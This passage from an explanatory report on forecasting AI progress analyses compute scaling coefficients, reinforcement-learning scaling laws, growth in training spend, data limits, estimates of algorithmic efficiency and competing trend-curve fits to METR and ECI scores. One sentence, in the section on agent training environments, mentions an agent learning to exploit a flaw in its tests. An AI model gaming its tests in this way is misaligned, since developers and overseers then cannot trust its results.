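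The coefficient is also smaller for models trained with more compute. When Mertens and colleagues split 122 AI models from major developers at the median compute, they found a coefficient of 1.10 for the lower-compute half and 0.47 for the higher-compute half. Ten times more compute would raise a score of 50% to 75% in the lower half but only to 61% in the higher half. Applying the overall coefficient of 0.79 to frontier models would therefore overestimate their gains. Part of the difference may come from poor data, though, because the compute figures for large proprietary models are outside estimates, and random errors in a predictor pull its coefficient towards zero.

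### How much compute explains

Differences in compute account for 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 AI models, and about 45% among those from the major developers. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best AI model's estimated performance to compute. This figure is not directly comparable with the other two, which measure variation between AI models.

Much of the frontier result depends on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues compare Llama 2 70B, the best AI model in their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best in their last. In their data, compute rises from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP between the two. At 0.79 units of log-odds per factor of ten, that predicts a gain of 2.9 units, more than the 2.5 that occurred. But their figure for GPT-4.5 is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run.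 If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute accounts for at most 2.2 units of the gain. With the coefficient for larger AI models, it accounts for 1.3, or about half. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the outside estimates and still found that compute was the main driver, but that check excludes the large proprietary AI models whose compute is in doubt.

Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the compute coefficient over the period they studied. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether the relationship between compute and capability holds across generations of AI models by fitting curves to one generation and checking them on the next. They used about 7,000 versions of AI models and six benchmarks. For each level of pre-training compute, they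 estimated the score that only the top 2% of AI models exceed after post-training. At 10²⁴ FLOP, this estimated score is 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later AI models scoring below the curve fitted to earlier ones stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the curve kept rising, so the same amount of compute allowed higher scores in each period. Zhang and colleagues also found that before post-training, larger AI models sometimes score lower than smaller ones, while the best scores after post-training rise consistently with compute. Compute is therefore a better predictor of the score developers can reach through post-training than of the score before it.

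The four stable results are weaker evidence than they seem, because each test period lasted only three months and the test covered only compute levels that earlier AI models had already reached. Even a flat line that didn't depend on compute missed the intended share by just 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the compute curve. The change in mathematics is more relevant to forecasts of reasoning models, whose developers have trained them heavily in that subject.

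### The compute that pre-training figures miss

Reasoning models use large amounts of compute outside pre-training. During reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at each problem. It then uses more compute to generate intermediate steps whenever it answers a question. Training compute figures do not include this inference compute. The same model can score differently depending on how long it is allowed to work.

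Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as for its pre-training. OpenAI then increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. If a developer starts at DeepSeek's ratio, a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raises total training compute by only about a third and leaves pre-training compute unchanged. An equation that predicts capability from total or pre-training compute will therefore miss most of the growth in reinforcement learning.

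Pre-training runs stopped growing for a while. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause to a chip shortage and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models, including o1, out of their main analysis because they had no data on answer-time compute. When they included these models, frontier progress depended less on training compute, although compute remained the largest factor. The missing data may be hard to obtain. Even among non-reasoning models, they found the training dataset size for only 291. Anthropic's IPO filing gives the company's total compute bill, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company does not disclose how it divides compute between training, research and serving customers.

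Chip counts are a poor substitute for data on inference compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### How gains from reinforcement learning scale

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) looking for a scaling law for reinforcement learning. Their formula is

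R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) · 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_C is the share of attempts that succeed on test problems after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, and R_0 is the share before this training. A is the ceiling on R_C, C_mid is the compute at which the AI model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply R_C rises. A and B are unrelated to the constants in the pre-training formula.

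With a starting success rate of 20%, a ceiling of 61% and a B of 1, the AI model succeeds on about 24% of attempts at a tenth of C_mid, 41% at C_mid, 57% at ten times C_mid and 61% at a hundred times C_mid. The first two tenfold increases each add about 17 points, and the third adds about three. A forecaster who had seen only the first two increases would have no reason to expect the third gain to be so small.

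Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter AI model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. They also found that the ceiling depends on the training method. For example, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Each fitted curve therefore applies to one model, training method and set of problems. If a laboratory changes any of these between releases, the results will follow a different curve.

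The shape of the curve is harder to establish than these fits suggest. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a formula that has no ceiling, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the observed results with an average R² above 0.99. Predictions in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used in the fit, but those for coding and planning varied more. Flattening typically appears only late in training, at levels of compute that most researchers cannot afford, so a forecaster can't tell from early results whether a ceiling is near.

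### Current growth in compute and spending

The growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), *Leading AI companies* and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 × |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 × |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4 × |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3 × |
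| OpenAI's computing power, 2023 to 2025 | about 4 × |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 × |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 × |

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Chip performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year, so if Anthropic's costs follow chip prices, a fourfold rise in spending in a year could mean a sixfold rise in computing power.

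Total compute spending also includes the cost of serving customers, which doesn't train the next AI model. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's compute bill rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. The part for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold, from at least $1.20 billion to at least $5.93 billion. At OpenAI, by contrast, the share of compute used for research and training fell from 2024 to 2025, to about half. Two companies with the same growth in total compute can therefore differ considerably in how much training compute they add.

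The fivefold annual growth in training compute is an average since 2020, and the latest data do not show whether it has continued. In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, from July 2025. If the trend had continued, the largest run a year later would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers may not have done a run that large, or they may have done one without disclosing it.

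Growth in training compute may also slow for practical reasons. Developers have made training runs about 1.4 times as long each year, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and on current trends frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster. If OpenAI's data center plans mean 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold.

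### Will fast progress end when reinforcement learning fills the budget?

*METR Time Horizons* argues that the recent faster growth in the time horizon is temporary. The post estimates this growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributes the increase to reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning uses a small share of compute, a developer can increase it tenfold without a much larger budget. Once that share is large, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The author expects a slowdown in 2026 and a full return to seven-month doublings in 2027.

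The arithmetic supports a limit at roughly that time. Reinforcement learning took 3.6% of DeepSeek's total training compute. If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold a year from that share while the total grows fourfold, its share reaches 9% after one year, 23% after two and 56% after three. If it grows tenfold every six months, its share reaches 90% after one year. At least one company has apparently passed half already. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, increased reinforcement learning 20-fold and then used more compute for post-training than for pre-training.

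However, this does not imply a full return to the old pace. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute adds the same gain, slowing growth from tenfold to fourfold a year reduces the yearly gain to log 4 / log 10, or about 60%, of what it was. If reinforcement learning accounted for the whole difference between the old pace and the new one, which is about half of current progress, overall progress would fall to about 80% of its current speed. It would fall to the old pace, 50% of the current speed, only if the gain from each tenfold increase also disappeared, as it does near the ceiling of an S-curve.

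Results so far in 2026 do not show a slowdown. Epoch AI reported in November that the ECI frontier was still rising linearly at 14 points a year, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September 2026 is almost exactly on that line. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* revisits a prediction that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached half of that in February, though METR's estimate was very uncertain. A writer at Redwood Research had expected progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025 but now expects it to be faster, partly because AI models have become more useful for AI research.

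The best evidence for the slowdown is in METR's 80% horizons. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* commented that the horizons rose quickly as reinforcement learning expanded, then returned to roughly their earlier slope after o3. The argument predicts this pattern, but the pattern rests on a handful of AI models and does not appear in the ECI. The forecast for 2026 looks wrong on current evidence, and it is too early to judge the one for 2027. Outsiders cannot test the mechanism directly without knowing what share of the leading laboratories' budgets goes to reinforcement learning.

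### Data as a predictor

The data coefficient c in the general equation can be positive or negative, depending on which side of the best ratio of tokens to parameters the AI models lie. In the pre-training formula, more tokens always lower the loss when the number of parameters is fixed. The general equation holds compute fixed instead, and because C = 6ND, more tokens then mean fewer parameters. This trade lowers the predicted loss between Gopher and Chinchilla, but raises it from 1.974 to 2.031 between Chinchilla and the 7-billion-parameter AI model in the table, which was trained on ten times as many tokens.

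Many developers now deliberately go far past that ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A developer with many users also has to pay to run the model, and a smaller model costs less to run. The 7-billion-parameter example would cost about a tenth as much per token as Chinchilla. A high token count may therefore mean that the developer plans to serve customers cheaply, rather than that it is trying to reach the frontier.

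The supply of text may also limit how far token counts can rise. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which developers would use up between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters using 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 54 times Grok 4's training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, training runs would reach that size about two and a half years after Grok 4. Developers who train small models on far more tokens per parameter would run out of text at a lower level of compute.

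Developers can train a model on the same text more than once, but the formula does not cover that case because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to training runs without repeated text. D counts every token the model processes, so a second pass through a library doubles D without adding any new text. An equation with D as a predictor would count both passes equally.

Data quality matters for the same reason. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by Bi and others that better data lower the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. Data quality may also partly explain Microsoft's high efficiency in the estimates by Mertens and colleagues, since Microsoft trained its Phi models on synthetic data, meaning text generated by other AI models. But the developer effect also includes engineering skill and any training aimed at the benchmark, and the regression cannot separate these from data quality.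 Synthetic data also make the token count a weaker measure of data supply, because a developer with enough compute can produce more.

In reinforcement learning, the AI model generates its own training text, and the developer has to supply problems whose answers a computer can check. Khatri and colleagues used about 53,000 mathematics problems and went through them several times. In their standard setup, each training step makes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, with up to about 14,000 tokens per attempt, so a single step can generate about 11 million tokens. Counting those tokens as data would mostly measure compute a second time.

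AI agents train on problems set in environments, such as a copy of a software project in which the agent can edit files and run tests. Forecasters have no common unit for measuring these environments, as they have the token for text. A simple count would treat an environment that teaches a skill useful across many tasks the same as one that only teaches the agent to exploit a flaw in its tests.

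## Estimating algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute an AI model needs to reach a given capability. It rises when developers find better network designs, training procedures or data. Forecasters usually can't observe it, so they estimate how much scores should have improved from extra compute and data, and treat the rest of the improvement as a gain in efficiency.

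*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares estimates of algorithmic efficiency to the Solow residual in economics. Economists subtract the growth explained by extra labour and capital from total output growth, and call the remainder productivity growth. This remainder also includes the effects of any inputs they left out or measured badly, as do estimates of algorithmic efficiency.

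### Effective compute

Forecasters often combine compute and efficiency in one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency multiplier

The multiplier compares current methods with those of a chosen starting date. If a developer now needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a level of performance that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at that date, the multiplier is 3, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

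In the general equation, b is the coefficient on the natural logarithm of compute and d is the coefficient on time. The multiplier grows each year by a factor of e^(d/b), which is how much compute would have to grow to match a year of better methods. This factor is very sensitive to b. If d is 0.3, the factor is 4.5 when b is 0.2 and 20 when b is 0.1.

### The first estimates

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019, developers could train an image classifier to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, with 44 times less compute. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argues that such figures depend heavily on the chosen level of performance. Early methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so later methods seem to add little. For a hard target, early methods might need an almost unlimited amount,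 so later methods seem to account for nearly all of the improvement.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, made the estimate that most later work on language models starts from. They collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard sets of text, and 231 of these had all the information they needed. They then took Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and let parameters and data become more effective each year:

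L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β, where N_eff = N·e^(g_N·t) and D_eff = D·e^(g_D·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the growth rates of efficiency in using parameters and data. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years. The equation has no floor E because E could not be estimated well from the data, and including it barely changed the halving time.

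"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" tests about 90 versions of its equation on observations left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute required to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The paper rounds this to about 8 months, with an interval of about 5 to 14. A halving time of h months means that efficiency improves by a factor of 2^(12/h) per year.

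| Halving time | Gain per year | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3× | 3.2 million× |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 12,000× |
| 14 months | 1.8× | 210× |

The two ends of the interval are only months apart, which compounds over nine years to a difference in efficiency of about 15,000×. The choice of equation adds uncertainty. Across the ten best versions, the interval runs from 1.5 to 17.6 months, or efficiency gains of 256× to 1.6× a year.

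Ho and colleagues (2024) extrapolated a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 22,000× between 2014 and 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Training compute contributed nearly 60% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. They caution that their data contain no direct example of a gain of even 10,000×. Nobody in 2014 spent a 2023-sized budget on 2014 methods, so the comparison relies on the equation.

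### Why compute and time are hard to separate

Because compute and methods have improved together, very different estimates of how much each contributed can fit the same scores. In the invented example below, equation A gives 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute and 2 points for each year. Equation B gives 4 points for the same increase in compute and 6 for each year.

| AI model | Training compute | Equation A | Equation B |
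|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 50 | 50 |
| Frontier, 2024 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 60 | 60 |
| Frontier, 2025 | 10^25.9 FLOP | 69.2 | 69.6 |
| Small, 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 54 | 62 |

The two equations differ by at most 0.4 points on the frontier models, well within benchmark noise. But A implies that efficiency improves 1.8-fold a year (10^(2/8)), while B implies 32-fold (10^(6/4)). The small 2025 model's score would distinguish between them, because its compute is unusually low for its date.

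Real data include some small recent models, but they are an imperfect test of algorithmic progress. According to a discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* on the forum LessWrong, techniques for training large AI models often work worse than older ones at small scale. Developers also have little reason to perfect methods for small budgets. Small recent models may therefore understate how far methods have advanced.

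Ho and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark study produced the capability scale behind the ECI, estimated the compute coefficient in three ways and got three very different rates of efficiency growth.

| Source of the compute coefficient | Coefficient | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Slope within three Llama families | 0.17 | 6× (1–50×) |
| Slope across all AI models | 0.22 | 2.7× (1.1–6.5×) |
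| Compute and date fitted together | about 0.12 | 20× (7–40×) |

Their main estimate, 6× a year, is based on comparing models within the same family, where differences in scores should mostly come from compute. But it depends on only 12 models, four from each of three families. Llama 3.1 alone gives 20× and Llama 2 alone gives 4×, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The slope across all models uses far more data but is probably too steep, because models with more compute also tend to be newer and have better methods.

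The efficiency gain and the compute coefficient used in a forecast need to come from the same row. With compute growing fivefold a year, combining the 20× gain with the coefficient of 0.22 from another row would imply about 1.0 unit of progress a year, nearly twice the observed pace.

Estimates can also be biased, even with a large sample, because developers often test methods in small experiments before deciding how much compute and data to use. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that the error can go either way. If developers with better methods also use more data, some of the gains from methods are attributed to data, and the estimate of progress is too low. If developers with weaker methods compensate with more data, the estimate is too high. In simulations with the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, a true rate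 of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

In a rough first estimate, Whitfill suggests that the 2024 study may have overstated the growth rate about ninefold, because it estimated an exponent on data of about 0.04, while experiments with fixed methods give about 0.37. Taken at face value, this correction would reduce a gain of 2.8× a year to about 1.12×. Whitfill acknowledges that the exponents could differ for other reasons, and the 2024 study attributes the gap to the size of the AI models in its data. The argument supports distrusting narrow intervals more strongly than it supports adopting the lower estimate.

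### Gains that grow with compute

Using a single efficiency multiplier means assuming that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time.

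The researchers began with a small transformer and replaced its modern components one by one. Most of these components had improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, the tested improvements gave a 7.9× gain over the LSTM, although multiplying their separate gains would predict 21.7×, so they partly overlap. Even with published estimates for untested changes, such as better data, the total stayed below 100×, far short of 22,000×.

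Training both designs at several sizes revealed a possible explanation. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The part of the loss above the floor fell with compute as C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. These exponents imply that the transformer's advantage grows about 1.9-fold each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

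Switching from Kaplan's recommended split between parameters and data to Hoffmann's also improves efficiency more in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023. At that size, moving from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352× gain, the better split gives 3.7×, and the other changes give 2.6×. Together they give about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year since 2012. In logarithmic terms, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total.

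*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) illustrates the consequence with a hypothetical case. Developers switch to transformers in 2018, when transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs, and then only increase compute until 2025, when transformers are 10N times as efficient. The usual method would show a further tenfold gain in efficiency, or 39% a year, although developers had not improved their algorithms since 2018.

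The measured rate of progress also depends on the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. A forecaster who extends the trend measured against LSTMs would predict rapid progress even if developers never improved on today's methods.

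These results are good evidence that a constant multiplier can mislead, but the 3,360× figure is much less certain. It relies on experiments with models of fewer than 30 million parameters, extrapolated across several orders of magnitude of compute. Varying the gap between the two exponents by 25%, while holding fixed the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives totals from 485× to 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year over 11 years.

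It is also unclear whether efficiency would keep improving if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If T is 10 and A is 100, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing without more compute, while doubling T raises capability to 400. However, the same paper suggests that researchers may have favoured methods that work well in large runs because they expected compute to grow. If compute stalled, they might look for other methods, and efficiency could keep improving.

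### Better data, distillation and post-training

The usual estimates of algorithmic efficiency include gains from better data as well as from new training methods. Ho and colleagues (2024) could not tell whether AI models needed less data because they learned more from each token or because the text was better. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data account for most of the gains, though he sees signs that new methods, including those behind reinforcement learning, have begun to contribute more.

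Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much newer data and newer training recipes each improve compute efficiency. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small AI models with combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. They measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

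Changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 44-fold improvement, so here too the improvements overlap when measured in compute. Because the experimenters chose the compute themselves, Whitfill's selection problem doesn't arise. The 1.57× rate lies between his first-pass correction of 1.12× and the original 2.8×. It may be too low for frontier models, since some recipe changes mainly keep very large training runs stable. The share due to data may be too high, because Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large AI models, which can learn from more varied text.

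A comparison with GPT-2 gives a similar overall rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and that a recent program called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The author attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware, which leaves 100×, or about 1.9× a year. The author guesses, without testing this breakdown, that better data contributed 8× and better learning methods 5×.

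Distillation, in which a developer trains a small AI model on the outputs of a larger one, is harder to fit into the definition. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. The usual figure for the smaller model leaves out the compute needed to train the larger one first, so distillation appears as a gain of about 33×. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it does not show that the teacher's training compute could have produced a more capable model.

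Excluding distilled models would avoid the problem if outsiders could identify them all. Ho and colleagues (2025) excluded those they could identify and estimated 6× a year. Including them lowered the estimate only to 5×. This is reassuring, but developers often do not disclose distillation, and Ho and colleagues suspect that even a frontier model such as o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

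Reasoning models partly replace training compute with compute used for each answer, so an estimate that counts only training compute overstates the efficiency gain. Epoch AI also reports that no estimate fully covers post-training improvements, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for them.

Companies may use yet another definition in their figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that his figure may include engineering that others count as compute growth. Suppose a company buys more chips, and connecting them lowers the share of their capacity it uses from 60% to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, but a forecaster who assumes 60% use when estimating compute has already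 counted it as compute growth.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

The compute needed to reach an existing capability can fall at a different rate than better methods improve the best AI models. The rate of compute savings matters for predicting when a smaller developer can match today's best models, while the rate of improvement at the top matters for predicting next year's best score.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the AI models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute over time. The median reduction was 16× a year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement of each line's reliability was 57× a year.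 Scher's overall estimate, which also takes other studies into account, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Catching up can be faster because later developers can train on the leader's outputs, copy published methods, and invest with more confidence, knowing the capability is possible. As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B after about seven and a half months, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That is an efficiency gain of about 40× a year, though one pair of models can't establish a general rate.

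The method is fragile because the first AI model to reach a score may have used an unusual amount of compute. Grok 3 was the first in Scher's data to score 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. The trend line for that score implies a gain of about 30,000× a year. A critic on LessWrong argued that the results were due to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both trained with a lot of compute. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted the correction but still thought the estimate was too high, partly because newer AI models have had more training aimed at benchmarks and use more compute to answer.

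Ho and colleagues (2025) used a similar method as a check and got rates between 2× and 400×, with a median of about 10×. They warn that careless comparisons can produce absurd figures. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain over a year would imply a 244-million-fold improvement in efficiency.

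The frontier rate could instead be higher. Hernandez and Brown argue that efficiency may improve faster before a capability first appears than afterwards. Older methods might have needed an impractically large amount of compute to reach that capability, but nobody trains a model at that scale, so the gain is missing from the data. To measure it, a forecaster would need to know how well old methods would have performed with today's compute budgets.

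In Epoch AI's review, Anson Ho, who co-authored the 2024 and 2025 studies, gives a best guess that algorithmic efficiency, including post-training gains, improves about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. If training compute grows 5× a year, effective compute would grow between 10× and 250× a year across that interval. Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could produce the central figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a rate of 10× a year would imply nearly a million-fold gain between two models with fairly similar designs.

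## Choosing the shape of the trend line

Because compute and algorithmic efficiency are hard to measure separately, many forecasters extrapolate capability scores directly. They first have to choose the shape of the curve, and past scores are rarely enough to determine it.

### Why good fits diverge

Suppose the best AI model scored 100, 110 and 124 on an index in three successive years. Five common types of curve each fit all three scores to within 1.4 points.

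| Curve | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 99.3 | 111.3 | 123.3 | 135 | 171 |
| Sigmoid | 100 | 110 | 124 | 138 | 155 |
| Quadratic | 100 | 110 | 124 | 142 | 220 |
| Exponential | 100 | 110 | 124 | 144 | 263 |
| Hyperbolic | 100 | 110 | 124 | 145 | 460 |

The linear curve adds 12 points every year. The quadratic adds 10, then 14, then 18, so its yearly gain grows by a fixed amount. The exponential's yearly gain grows by a fixed percentage, here 40% a year. On the hyperbolic curve, that percentage also rises, and the score goes to infinity in year 7. The sigmoid speeds up at first, then slows towards a ceiling, here about 157. Its inflection point is the date when it stops speeding up.

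Nobody expects an infinite score. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that people who use hyperbolic equations typically expect them to fail before the critical date. Such an equation may hold only briefly and still cover a huge range of capability, because most of the growth comes near the end. Exponential growth also runs into limits eventually. The same paper derives the usual sigmoid, called logistic growth, by subtracting a small term from the exponential:

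rate of growth = kA − kA²/K

A is capability, k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. When A is a tenth of K, growth is only 10% slower than on the pure exponential, so the ceiling is very hard to estimate from early data. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons, since small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

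Whether a trend is called linear or exponential also depends on the units. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the time horizon doubles steadily, which is exponential growth in hours but a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon. Because the ECI roughly tracks that logarithm, Epoch AI's "linear" trend and METR's "exponential" one describe much the same progress. An exponential curve in the logarithm of the horizon is far steeper, because the doublings come faster and faster.

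A straight line on METR's chart does not necessarily mean steady gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR had assumed that a task's difficulty for AI models rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore required a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

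Their equations predicted success on held-out tasks better than the standard method on all twelve of their measures. They do not dispute the exponential growth. They also found that METR's published horizons almost exactly match a rescaled measure of general ability, which suggests that the standard method partly smooths over the flat stretch. But tasks longer than about 30 hours may not keep the same relation between time and difficulty, and a new flat or steep stretch would bend the trend line even if the pace of underlying progress stayed the same.

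### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's study of April 2026 compared curves by how well they predicted scores they had not yet been fitted to. It used four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability, which Epoch AI built from answers to individual questions on several benchmarks
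- a similar index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks that AI models solve by writing code

The eight candidates run roughly from slowest growth to fastest. In the equations, y is the score and t is time in years.

| Candidate | Equation | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant in each group |
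| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined at a breakpoint | Constant, with at most one change |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by a fixed amount |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Rises without limit as t nears t₀ |

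Epoch AI prepared four versions of each dataset. One contained the record-setting AI models and another the main numbered releases. The other two contained daily values, one carrying the best score forward until the next record and the other interpolating between records. The broad conclusions held for all four.

None of the eight candidate shapes approaches an upper limit, so the study can show that progress sped up but provides little evidence about whether a plateau is coming.

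### One validation step in numbers

In expanding-window validation, the forecaster hides the later data, fits each curve to the earlier data, and measures how far its predictions are from the hidden values. The forecaster then extends the window of earlier data by one observation and repeats the process. This imitates real forecasting, where the curve has to be fitted without future data.

A small version of this comparison can be made with five horizons that METR (2026) published for its newer task set: 3.5 and 3.6 minutes for two versions of GPT-4, about 5 for GPT-4o, 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 121 for o3. Epoch AI's figures differ because its data include more models. The data here end with o3's release in April 2025, and the task is to predict the horizon of GPT-5, released that August. Both curves are fitted to the natural logarithm of the horizon.

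| | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Typical miss on the five fitted AI models | 1.9-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Forecast for GPT-5 | 118 minutes | 515 minutes |
| Measured horizon of GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Error in the logarithm | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The quadratic fits past releases far better than the line does, but it predicts the next release less accurately. METR measured a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. When the fitting window includes GPT-5, the line predicts 265 minutes for that model and the quadratic predicts 1,171.

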